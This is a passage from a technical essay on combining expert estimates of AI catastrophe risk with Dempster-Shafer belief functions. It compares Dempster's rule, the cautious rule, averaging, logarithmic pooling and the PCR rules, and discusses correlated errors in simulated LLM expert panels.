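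In his own argument, Dempster assumes that the sources are independent, which justifies the multiplication, and then removes the impossible combinations. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, objects that the second step conflicts with the assumption of independence. Once the jury has heard the accusations, it knows that the witnesses can't both be reliable, so their reliability is no longer independent. Shafer's story about coded messages avoids this problem because the senders choose their codes independently before anyone compares the messages. But Wilson thinks it will often be very hard to say whether real evidence resembles such messages.

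He therefore derives the rule from four conditions and proves that no other rule meets them all. Two of the conditions are hard to dispute, since they require only that the probability be zero for any contradictory combination and for any combination that includes something already known to have zero probability.

The third condition is that ruling out a case should give the same result whether the analyst does it before or after combining the sources. Suppose the jury learns that Miss Scarlett is unreliable. It can ignore her from the start, which leaves a belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt, or it can start from the combined result and keep only the two cases in which she is unreliable. These have masses of 0.5 and 0.125, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

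The fourth condition is that a fact should leave a source's probabilities unchanged if it is certain and conflicts with nothing the source might mean. If there were ten suspects and a fingerprint proves that the murderer was Mustard or Plum, the probability that Mrs Peacock is reliable stays at 80%. A Bayesian could reasonably disagree. If all ten suspects were initially equally likely, and an unreliable Mrs Peacock would have named one at random, the fingerprint raises the probability that she is reliable to about 95%, because a random accusation would probably have fallen on someone the fingerprint clears.

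Wilson finds the last two conditions fairly reasonable, but says he doesn't know exactly when the third should hold. His proof is useful mainly because an analyst can check the conditions one by one, instead of asking whether the experts are "independent" in some vague sense.

### The same opinions, encoded in three ways

Lohn next takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in an AI catastrophe. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Dempster's rule gives very different results:

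| What the remainder means | Triplets | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 0.078 | 0.58 |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined evidence is uncommitted only if both experts' evidence is, which has a mass of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.32 supports catastrophe. In the second row, the experts agree on catastrophe with a mass of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a mass of 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042.

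The choice between these two encodings changes the belief by a factor of almost eight. Doubling the second expert's confidence to 40% would change it less, from 0.32 to 0.49 in the first row and from 0.042 to 0.11 in the second. Finding out what an expert means by "20%" therefore matters more than finding out whether the expert should have said 40%.

The 0.042 is also lower than either expert's estimate. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, and explains the drop by saying that both experts are independently providing evidence against catastrophe. This holds only if both experts started from a probability of 50%. Hummel and Landy describe the more general Bayesian calculation, which multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each outcome and divides by the prior probability, the one held before seeing the evidence. If both experts started at 10% and their evidence moved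 them up to 15% and 20%, the combined probability is 28%. An analyst who writes ordinary probabilities as triplets without ignorance has in effect assumed the 50% starting point, probably without noticing.

### Separate people with the same evidence

Hummel and Landy illustrate independence by pairing every member of one group with every member of another. In the first group of 100 people, 15 consider catastrophe the only possible outcome and 85 rule nothing out. In the second group, the numbers are 20 and 80. Each pair forms a committee that keeps only the outcomes both members consider possible. Of the 10,000 committees, 6,800 rule nothing out and 3,200 keep only catastrophe, which gives the belief of 0.32.

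The result depends on pairing everyone with everyone, so that committed members are no more likely to meet each other than anyone else. If the experts relied on overlapping evidence, committed members would meet more often. With complete overlap, where the first expert's evidence can be sound only if the second's is too, the belief would be just 0.20.

This error is moderate with two experts but grows with the size of the panel. Suppose ten experts read the same report and each gives the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Dempster's rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80, although the panel has only one report and no expert thought it supported catastrophe to a degree above 0.15. With twenty experts, the belief would be 0.96. If the ten had instead given [0.15, 0.85, 0], the combined belief would be about 0.00000003. Counting one report repeatedly can therefore push the belief towards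 1 or towards 0, depending on whether the analyst leaves the remaining 0.85 uncommitted or counts it against catastrophe.

Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, states the requirement that the bodies of evidence be distinct. Two experts who have never met may rely on the same paper and so lack distinct evidence. One expert may also hold two distinct bodies of evidence, such as a trial she ran herself and another company's incident log.

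Experts on AI failures are likely to draw on much of the same evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, that people struggle to give informed judgements without data from evaluations and real incidents. Participants also worried that developers publicise favourable results and not failures. If they do, experts who rely on published results share the same facts and the same bias.

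Good elicitation practice adds to the overlap in experts' evidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers. Between two rounds of estimates, the experts met online to discuss one another's figures and reasons. The MIT panel's Delphi rounds also included such exchanges. They may well improve each expert's answer, but a second-round answer partly reflects the other experts' evidence. An analyst using Dempster's rule should therefore take the masses from the first round.

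### Panels of simulated experts

Human panels take a lot of experts' time. In the study by Barrett and colleagues, a single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones, which Barrett and colleagues say could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity.

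In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared two sources of diversity in a simulated panel, different personas and different models. On the same ransomware questions, different personas on one model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 points after a simulated mediator had summarised their arguments. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and Lorenz and Fritz warn that the spread within a panel does not show how large the uncertainty is. Human panels also converge, but less. By one measure, their spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, while that of a panel simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.49 to 0.19.

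Different models do not solve the problem either, because they often make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators gave was counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Human annotators also shared errors, but fewer, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators across three sets of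 questions.

More capable models may be less independent as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Ten open-weight judges (five models, each with two kinds of prompt) counted as about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Adding weaker open-weight models helped more, because they and the leading models tended to fail on different items.

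As a rough illustration, ten models that each gave [0.15, 0, 0.85] but counted as 3.5 sources would combine to a belief of about 0.43 instead of 0.80. This is not an established correction, and Hossain and colleagues stress that their figure summarises lost information and does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. Both studies used tasks with known answers. Nobody can yet measure the errors in judgements about future failures, so the correlation between those errors can't be calculated.

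*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) seems to point the other way, because different models playing the same security experts in a survey rarely gave similar answers. But the models also agreed poorly with the human experts, and even a single model only partly repeated its own answers when asked again. Sources that disagree because their answers are partly random do not supply independent evidence.

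*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports a similar result for simulated members of the public, whose opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. The usual remedies, such as detailed backstories or more random sampling, weakened the correlations by making the answers more random. An analyst therefore can't infer independence from how much the answers vary.

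Jackson and colleagues also raise the concern that a language model estimating the risk from AI systems has much the same design as those systems, and that its training data shape its estimates. If a whole class of models has a blind spot about how such models fail, a larger simulated panel will repeat it more often.

### Three ways to treat shared evidence

The simplest remedy is to average the masses on each set. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) attributes this rule to Murphy. Ten identical judgements average to the same judgement, so ten readers of one report stay at 0.15. But averaging gives no extra weight to new evidence, so the result would still be 0.15 if ten experts each found a different reason for concern.

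Denœux's *cautious rule* is designed for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. When an expert assigns some mass to one claim and the rest to ignorance, the mass on ignorance serves as a weight, and a smaller weight means stronger evidence. The weights for Lohn's two experts are 0.85 and 0.80. Dempster's rule multiplies them, which leaves 0.68 on ignorance and gives a belief of 0.32. The cautious rule keeps only the smaller weight, 0.80, and gives a belief of 0.20. This treats the first expert's evidence as already included in the second's. If ten experts read the same report and give the same weight, the cautious rule produces the same belief as it would for one of them.

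An analyst first breaks a more complicated mass function down into simple pieces of evidence, one for each set of answers, then keeps the smaller weight for each set and combines the results with Dempster's rule. This works only if every expert has left some mass on the whole frame. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* explains that rules which leave repeated information unchanged are especially useful when nobody can trace the origin of each item. That is often true of opinions about AI. But the cautious rule keeps the strongest evidence for each set, so one overconfident expert can determine the result.

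The usual alternative to a plain average of probabilities is *logarithmic pooling*, which Lohn extends to masses. With two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies their masses on each set, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. For the triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why the method makes sense for probabilities. The logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence. If the experts start from the same prior, logarithmic pooling gives the probability that someone with that prior would reach from evidence of average strength. If the experts' evidence is independent, the strengths should be added instead of averaged. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the choice between this kind of pooling and multiplication depends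 on whether the experts' information is shared or private.

The table shows the belief in catastrophe for Lohn's two experts under each method:

| Method | Remainder is ignorance | Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Same, with 30% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.32 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Cautious rule | 0.20 | Not available | 0.059 |
| Averaging | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.053 |
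| Logarithmic pooling | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.052 |

With averaging or logarithmic pooling, the choice between the first two encodings no longer affects the belief. It still affects the plausibility, which is 1 in the first column and about 0.17 in the second.

Logarithmic pooling has a weakness that these examples don't show, which is that if any expert assigns a mass of zero, the corresponding pooled mass is also zero, whatever the other experts assign. If one expert gives [0.5, 0, 0.5] and another gives [0, 0.5, 0.5], both experts' evidence is lost and the pool is [0, 0, 1], or total ignorance.

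The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes, even with ordinary probabilities. Suppose one expert gives 20% to destroyed data, 5% to a leak and 75% to no failure, while another gives 5%, 20% and 75%. Both put the chance of failure at 25%. Pooling the three outcomes separately gives a 21% chance of failure, but pooling just "failure" and "no failure" gives 25%. Averaging does not have this problem.

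### Does it matter when new evidence arrives?

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging partly because of its *external Bayesianity*, which he describes as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. In his test, experts A and B either each combine with a third expert, C, before combining with each other, or combine with each other first and then with C. He says that averaging gives different answers for the two orders.

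Taken literally, the test does not distinguish between the methods. If A, B and C say 10%, 30% and 50%, averaging A with B gives 20%, and averaging that with C gives 35%. Averaging A with C gives 30% and B with C gives 40%, and the average of those two results is also 35%.

Under the standard definition, as stated in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a method is externally Bayesian if pooling the opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. Suppose two experts put the probability of a failure at 10% and 50%, and both then learn something that is four times as likely if the failure is coming as if it is not. With logarithmic pooling, the result is 57% in either order. With averaging, it is 63% if the analyst pools first and 55% if the experts update first. Lohn's description would fit this definition if A and B used Bayes'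 theorem to update on C's opinion as new evidence, and the analyst pooled only A's and B's opinions.

The property is useful for a panel that meets repeatedly, because a new incident report should have the same effect whether the experts read it before or after the analyst pools their views. But it applies only to evidence that every expert receives. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) contrasts it with a condition in which only one expert updates. Dietrich and List use that condition to characterise pooling by multiplication. If only one of two experts has seen a fact that should multiply the odds by four, logarithmic pooling multiplies the pooled odds by only two.

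Pooling masses in Lohn's way also loses external Bayesianity once the experts express ignorance. Suppose two experts give the triplets [0.5, 0, 0.5] and [0, 0.5, 0.5], and new evidence has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Pooling the experts first gives total ignorance, and adding the new evidence by Dempster's rule then gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.20. If each expert combines the new evidence with their own triplet before pooling, the belief is 0.38. So the property that makes the method attractive for probabilities can fail in the situation for which Lohn proposes belief functions.

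### Panels with some shared evidence

Most real panels have both shared and separate evidence. Suppose ten experts have read a published test report and each assigns [0.15, 0, 0.85], while ten others have studied a company's incident logs and each assigns [0.2, 0, 0.8]. An analyst can average within each group and then combine the two averages with Dempster's rule, which gives a belief of 0.32. Applying the rule to all twenty judgements would give 0.98.

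To do this, the questionnaire has to ask about one body of evidence at a time, as Curley did with the murder case, rather than about failure in general. Someone also has to decide which bodies of evidence are separate. *Intégration d'une mesure d'indépendance pour la fusion d'informations* (2015) criticises Denœux's work on the cautious rule for not clearly defining dependence. The decision can be difficult even in this simple example, because the test report and the incident logs may come from different organisations but concern the same version of an AI agent. A new version could then make both out of date at once.

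## What happens when experts contradict each other?

Dempster's rule discards every combination of judgements in which two experts can't both be right, then scales up what is left. This changes little when the experts mostly agree, but if they mostly disagree, the result can depend on a tiny remainder that neither expert thought important.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to the rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who first raised it in 1979. Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can lead to paradoxical outcomes, and refers readers to Zadeh's 1986 paper, *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. In Zadeh's example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis, the second gives 0.99 to concussion, and both give 0.01 to a tumour.

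The doctors agree only when both name the tumour, and this combination has a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other combination pairs two different diseases, so the conflict K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives a belief of 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The size of the shared mass makes no difference, as *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* points out. If each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million, the belief would still be 1.

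The zeros cause this result. The first doctor put no mass on concussion or on any set that includes it, so its plausibility is 0. Multiplying the second doctor's 0.99 by this 0 gives 0. A plausibility of 0 from either doctor therefore rules out a disease, and the tumour is the only one that neither doctor ruled out.

Larger panels make vetoes more dangerous. Suppose one expert on the company's AI agent gives 0.6 to destroyed data and 0.4 to disobedience, while another gives 0.2 to a leak and 0.8 to no failure. One expert or the other has vetoed each of the four answers, so K is 1 and the rule requires dividing 0 by 0. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, show that this happens whenever experts who put all their mass on single answers veto every answer between them. With ten such experts, a few careless zeros are enough to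 rule out every answer.

If an expert rules out disobedience this year, the combined plausibility of disobedience stays at 0 no matter how many incident reports arrive next year, unless the analyst removes that expert's judgement.

### Is the rule at fault, or the doctors?

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Denœux mentions the argument that such problems often come from an incorrect or incomplete model of the situation. The first doctor's numbers make concussion impossible, not just unlikely, and the second doctor's numbers do the same for meningitis. If both doctors are right, the patient must have a tumour, so a belief of 1 in that diagnosis is correct.

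Bayesian probability also gives the tumour a probability of 1, because it too multiplies the doctors' probabilities, and the zeros remain whatever the prior is. *Why Dempster’s Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* argues that the two methods agree only when no source assigns any belief to ignorance and the prior is uniform or vacuous. This limits how far Bayes can be used to defend Dempster's rule, but it doesn't rescue Zadeh's objection, because one doctor's zero rules out a diagnosis under both methods.

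The third reply is that nobody should trust a doctor completely. If an analyst discounts each doctor by 5%, the first doctor's masses become 0.9405 on meningitis, 0.0095 on a tumour and 0.05 on the whole frame. The second doctor's masses are the same, with concussion in place of meningitis. Most of the surviving mass now comes from cases in which one doctor is right and the other is unreliable. The resulting beliefs are 0.48 in meningitis, 0.48 in concussion and 0.011 in a tumour.

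The size of the discount matters more than this suggests:

| Discount for each doctor | Combined belief in a tumour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.057 |
| 1% | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.011 |

Denœux recommends leaving some mass on the whole frame in most judgements, even if it is very small, because evidence is rarely conclusive. This prevents one expert from ruling out a hypothesis alone. But if each doctor leaves only 0.01% on the whole frame, the combined belief in a tumour is still about 34 times what either doctor gave it.

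*DSmT*, a paper on a rival framework called Dezert-Smarandache theory, dismisses discounting as an ad hoc way around the problem. That criticism is fair if the analyst chooses 5% only after seeing an absurd result. It is weaker if the figure comes from a record of the doctors' past errors, or if the experts themselves assign some mass to ignorance. The two experts on the AI agent assigned 0.4 and 0.3 to ignorance, so neither can rule out a possibility alone.

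Three critics of Dempster's rule, Dezert, Tchamova and Han, tried to settle the matter with an experiment in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They represented the two doctors' opinions as two branches of an electronic circuit with three lamps, using 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. One branch sent nine times as much current through the first lamp as through the third, and the other sent nine times as much through the second as through the third. With both branches on, the lamps' shares of the current were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is the average of the two inputs and very different from the result of Dempster's rule. But the circuit adds currents, so it could hardly have produced anything except an average, and the experiment doesn't show that two medical opinions should combine the same way.

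### A veto with little conflict

Dempster's rule can be unsafe even when K is low, as Tchamova and Dezert show in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*. Many users of the theory had concluded otherwise from Zadeh's example. In a numerical version of Tchamova and Dezert's example, the first doctor gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion". The second gives 0.7 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.1 to a tumour and 0.2 to the whole frame. K is only 0.1, yet the combined masses are 0.6 and 0.4, identical to the first doctor's, so the second doctor's opinion has no effect on the result.

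The same thing happens if the second doctor puts 0.9 on a tumour, which raises K to 0.9. The first doctor has ruled out a tumour, so the combination discards everything the second says about it. The rest of the second opinion doesn't distinguish meningitis from concussion, so it adds nothing to the first.

Tchamova and Dezert reject the defence that the first doctor must know that a tumour is impossible. They argue that each doctor has seen only part of the evidence, so "impossible" can only mean impossible as far as that doctor knows. They conclude that the theory contradicts itself. That seems too strong, since a doctor who means "impossible as far as I know" should not give a tumour a plausibility of 0. If the first doctor leaves just 5% to ignorance and the second still puts 0.9 on a tumour, the combined belief in a tumour is 0.31. If a source leaves any mass on the whole frame, Dempster's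 rule can return that source's judgement unchanged only if the other source knows nothing at all.

The example still depends on a zero, but it shows that an analyst who looks for trouble by checking K will miss some vetoes. Checking each expert's masses for answers with a plausibility of 0 is easy and catches every veto.

The argument continues in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024), which starts from the same example of two doctors and proposes another replacement for Dempster's rule.

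### Five places to put the conflict

Most alternatives to Dempster's rule also start by multiplying the masses and finding the combinations that conflict, but they differ in what they do with the conflicting mass. The two experts on the AI agent show how much this can matter. Expert 1 gave 0.3 to destroyed data, 0.3 to "destroyed data or a leak" and 0.4 to the whole frame. Expert 2 gave 0.5 to no failure, 0.2 to disobedience and 0.3 to the whole frame.

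The combinations that don't clash put 0.09 on destroyed data, 0.09 on "destroyed data or a leak", 0.08 on disobedience, 0.20 on no failure and 0.12 on the whole frame, for a total of 0.58. The remaining 0.42 is conflict. In all of it, Expert 1 points to an accident or a leak, while Expert 2 points to no failure (0.30) or disobedience (0.12).

**Dempster's rule** divides the surviving masses by 0.58, which makes the conflict disappear. Belief in "some serious failure" is 0.26 / 0.58, or 0.45.

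**Smets's rule** skips the rescaling and leaves the 0.42 on the empty set, where it may be a sign that the list of answers is incomplete. Every answer then has lower belief and plausibility than under Dempster's rule. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that Smets rescales later, when he turns the masses into a probability for making decisions, so the conflict is still hidden in the end.

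**Yager's rule** adds the 0.42 to ignorance. Smarandache and Dezert explain in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* that a result based on conflicting sources is unreliable, so the rule uses K to discount it. Lohn thinks this rule may be the better choice when the conflict arises because each expert is partly ignorant. For his two experts with the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], it gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which is a lot of ignorance given that both experts claimed none and largely agreed.

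**Dubois and Prade's rule** assumes that when two sources contradict each other, one of them is right. It moves each piece of conflict to the union of the two claims. The 0.15 from "destroyed data" against "no failure" goes to "destroyed data or no failure", and the 0.06 from "destroyed data" against "disobedience" goes to "destroyed data or disobedience".

**Proportional conflict redistribution** returns each piece of conflict to the two claims that produced it, in proportion to their masses. There are several versions, of which the best known is PCR5. "Destroyed data" had a mass of 0.3 and "no failure" had 0.5, so they divide their 0.15 in the ratio 3 to 5, which gives 0.056 to destroyed data and 0.094 to no failure. For two experts, the general formula is:

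m(X) = m∩(X) + Σ [ m₁(X)² × m₂(Y) / (m₁(X) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(X)² × m₁(Y) / (m₂(X) + m₁(Y)) ]

Here m∩(X) is the mass that X receives from combinations that don't clash, and the sum runs over all sets Y that share no answer with X.

The results for "some serious failure" are:

| Rule | Where the 0.42 goes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Rescaled away | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Smets | The empty set | 0.26 | 0.38 |
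| Yager | Ignorance | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Dubois and Prade | The union of the clashing claims | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| PCR5 | Back to the clashing claims | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Plain averaging | No products, so no conflict | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before their judgements were combined, Expert 1 had a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, and Expert 2 had 0.2 and 0.5. These intervals don't overlap, yet PCR5 combines them into one only 0.12 wide, from 0.49 to 0.61. A manager who saw only that result might think the experts had nearly agreed. Yager's rule gives the widest interval, from 0.26 to 0.80, which is a better warning of the disagreement but gives the manager little help in making a decision.

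Dubois and Prade's rule has the advantage of preserving what conflicting experts still agree on. When Expert 1 points to an accident and Expert 2 to disobedience, they disagree about the kind of failure but agree that there will be one. The rule assigns the 0.12 from these combinations to sets that contain only failures, so it still counts towards "some serious failure". Yager's rule moves it to ignorance, and Dempster's rule discards it.

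This makes some rules sensitive to how the company phrases its question. Suppose it had asked only whether there will be a serious failure, and received the triplets [0.6, 0, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.5, 0.3]. K would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. The belief would rise from 0.45 to 0.54 under Dempster's rule, from 0.49 to 0.54 under PCR5, and from 0.26 to 0.38 under Yager's rule. It would not change under Dubois and Prade's rule or averaging.

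In Zadeh's example, Yager's rule assigns 0.9999 to ignorance, so it discards almost all the information in the doctors' reports. PCR5 assigns almost 0.5 each to meningitis and concussion, and 0.0003 to a tumour, well below the 0.01 that both doctors gave it. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and gives a tumour a plausibility of 0.02. This last result is probably closest to what a sensible colleague would conclude from the two reports.

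If an analyst suspects that one source is wrong but doesn't know which, Denœux recommends the more cautious *disjunctive rule*, which takes the union of the two claims even when they are compatible. For the AI agent, this gives a belief in failure of 0.12 and a plausibility of 1.

### What the alternatives give up

Dempster's rule is *associative*, so an analyst can combine the experts' judgements in any grouping and get the same answer. Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule are also associative, but Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, and PCR5 are not.

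Suppose two experts give the triplet [0.6, 0, 0.4] for a serious failure and a third gives [0, 0.6, 0.4]. If the analyst uses Yager's rule to combine the two who agree and then adds the third, the belief in failure is 0.34. If the analyst starts with two who disagree and then adds the remaining one, it is 0.55. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the order of combination differs. To avoid this, Smarandache and Dezert describe storing the products without redistributing any conflict, combining each new expert's triplet with the stored products, and redistributing only at the end. This gives 0.34 in any order, but the analyst has to keep the unfinished calculation for as long as the panel continues.

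A worse problem with PCR5 is that its result for a panel can depend on the order in which the experts are combined. In *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule*, Martin and Osswald (2018) consider one expert who is certain of A and two who are certain of B. Combining the experts one at a time gives A a mass of either 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the order. They propose a variant, PCR6, that combines all the experts at once and gives A a mass of one third.

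In one published example, four experts on a panel of five each give A a mass of 0.58, and the fifth gives B 0.57. The remaining mass is spread over answers with one supporter each. The combination rule PCR5 favours B, with 0.24 against 0.19 for A, while PCR6 favours A, with 0.51 against 0.12 for B. The results differ because PCR5 multiplies the masses of experts who support the same claim before it divides up their conflict with others. Four experts at 0.58 then count as 0.58⁴, or about 0.11, so support from more experts can reduce a claim's share. This is a strong reason not to use PCR5 with more than two experts.

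Averaging needs no redistribution and doesn't let one expert veto a hypothesis. But it lets an expert who knows nothing change the result, which should not happen. If a third expert expresses total ignorance by assigning all mass to the whole frame, the average belief in a failure of the AI agent falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Under Dempster's rule, the combined belief would stay at 0.45. *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* calls averaging too mechanical and poorly justified.

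No other rule is as well justified as Dempster's rule is when its conditions hold. Smarandache and Dezert, who invented the redistribution rules, concede that every combination rule is to some degree ad hoc. The students' answers in Curley's murder case were closer on average to Dempster's rule than to Yager's, but they varied too widely to give much guidance on which rule to use.

### Combining the concerned and the sceptics

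The two groups in the 2023 forecasting experiment put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and 0.001. The table shows what Dempster's rule makes of them under three readings of their answers, using the triplets that Lohn suggests for groups with some ignorance:

| Concerned group | Sceptics | K | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.999, 0] | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
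| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

In the first row, neither group admits any ignorance, and the combined belief in catastrophe is about a third of the sceptics' figure. Adding the concerned group's estimate lowers the result because the rule treats any probability below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. Hardly anyone in either group would accept this as a summary of the debate.

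In the second row, both groups have almost no evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics have substantial evidence against it. The combined plausibility is 0.50, close to the sceptics' own, because the concerned group claims to know so little that it barely affects the result. In the third row, the concerned group uses "probability" to mean belief, and the combined belief is more than 400 times as high as in the first row.

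Changing the rule also has a large effect. For the triplets in the first row, the belief in catastrophe is 0.00025 with Yager's rule, 0.0003 with Dempster's, 0.018 with logarithmic pooling, 0.05 with PCR5 and 0.13 with averaging. The highest figure is about 500 times the lowest, a bigger difference than the 250-fold gap between the groups.

Logarithmic pooling looks like a reasonable compromise here, but vetoes affect it more severely than they affect Dempster's rule. Suppose an analyst treats the remainder as ignorance for Lohn's 15% expert and as certainty of no catastrophe for his 20% expert, which gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Before rescaling, the pooled masses are:

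- catastrophe: √(0.15 × 0.2) = 0.17
- no catastrophe: √(0 × 0.8) = 0
- ignorance: √(0.85 × 0) = 0

Rescaling turns this into [1, 0, 0]. Two experts who each thought catastrophe unlikely, or at least poorly supported, have produced certain catastrophe.

Under Dempster's rule, an expert vetoes an answer only by giving it a plausibility of 0. The first expert gave "no catastrophe" a plausibility of 0.85, so there is no veto and the rule gives [0.23, 0.77, 0]. Under logarithmic pooling, a *mass* of 0 is enough for a veto. An expert with no evidence against catastrophe isn't claiming that it is inevitable, but the pooled belief in catastrophe becomes 1 if the other expert assigns no mass to ignorance. Replacing each zero with 0.001 hardly helps, as the pooled belief is still 0.75. An analyst who wants to pool triplets that contain zeros would do better to average them.

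### K does not measure disagreement

K is a poor measure of how much experts disagree, despite its usual name, "conflict". If two experts both give [0.5, 0.5, 0], they agree completely, yet K is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. That is twice the K of 0.25 between the concerned group and the sceptics in the first row of the table above.

K is high here because each expert splits their judgement between incompatible answers, so the judgement partly conflicts with itself. Martin calls this *auto-conflict* and notes that it grows with the number of sources. With ten experts who all give [0.5, 0.5, 0], K reaches 0.998. A high K on a large panel may therefore mean only that the experts agree the question could go either way.

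One alternative is to measure the distance between two mass functions. The measure Martin prefers takes the difference between the experts' masses on each set, and allows for the fact that some sets overlap more than others. For two triplets it reduces to a simple formula:

d = √( ((C₁ − C₂)² + (N₁ − N₂)²) / 2 )

Identical judgements have a distance of 0, and two experts who are certain of opposite answers have a distance of 1. But an expert who gives [0.5, 0.5, 0] is at a distance of 0.5 from one who knows nothing, although K is 0 for the same pair. The 0 seems right, because someone without an opinion doesn't disagree with anyone.

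Martin therefore multiplies the distance by a second factor, which shrinks when the sets that one expert uses lie inside those that the other uses. He offers a strict and a lenient version of this factor. The strict version counts every pair made up of one set from each expert, and finds the proportion in which the first set lies inside the second. It does this in both directions and subtracts the larger proportion from one. It gives sensible results for the examples so far:

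| Pair of judgements | K | Distance | Distance × strict factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5, 0] twice | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 0] and total ignorance | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| The two experts on the AI agent, full frame | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The lenient version requires only that each set used by one expert lie inside *some* set used by the other, which makes it nearly useless for elicited judgements. It gives a conflict of 0 for all four pairs, including the concerned group and the sceptics, because both groups put some mass on catastrophe and some on no catastrophe. It also gives 0 whenever either expert assigns any mass to the whole frame, which represents ignorance, because every set lies inside it.

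Even the strict version treats a gap between 0.25 and 0.001 as small, because all of these measures use differences between masses, not ratios. Disagreements about rare catastrophes are often about the ratio, so an analyst should report it as well.

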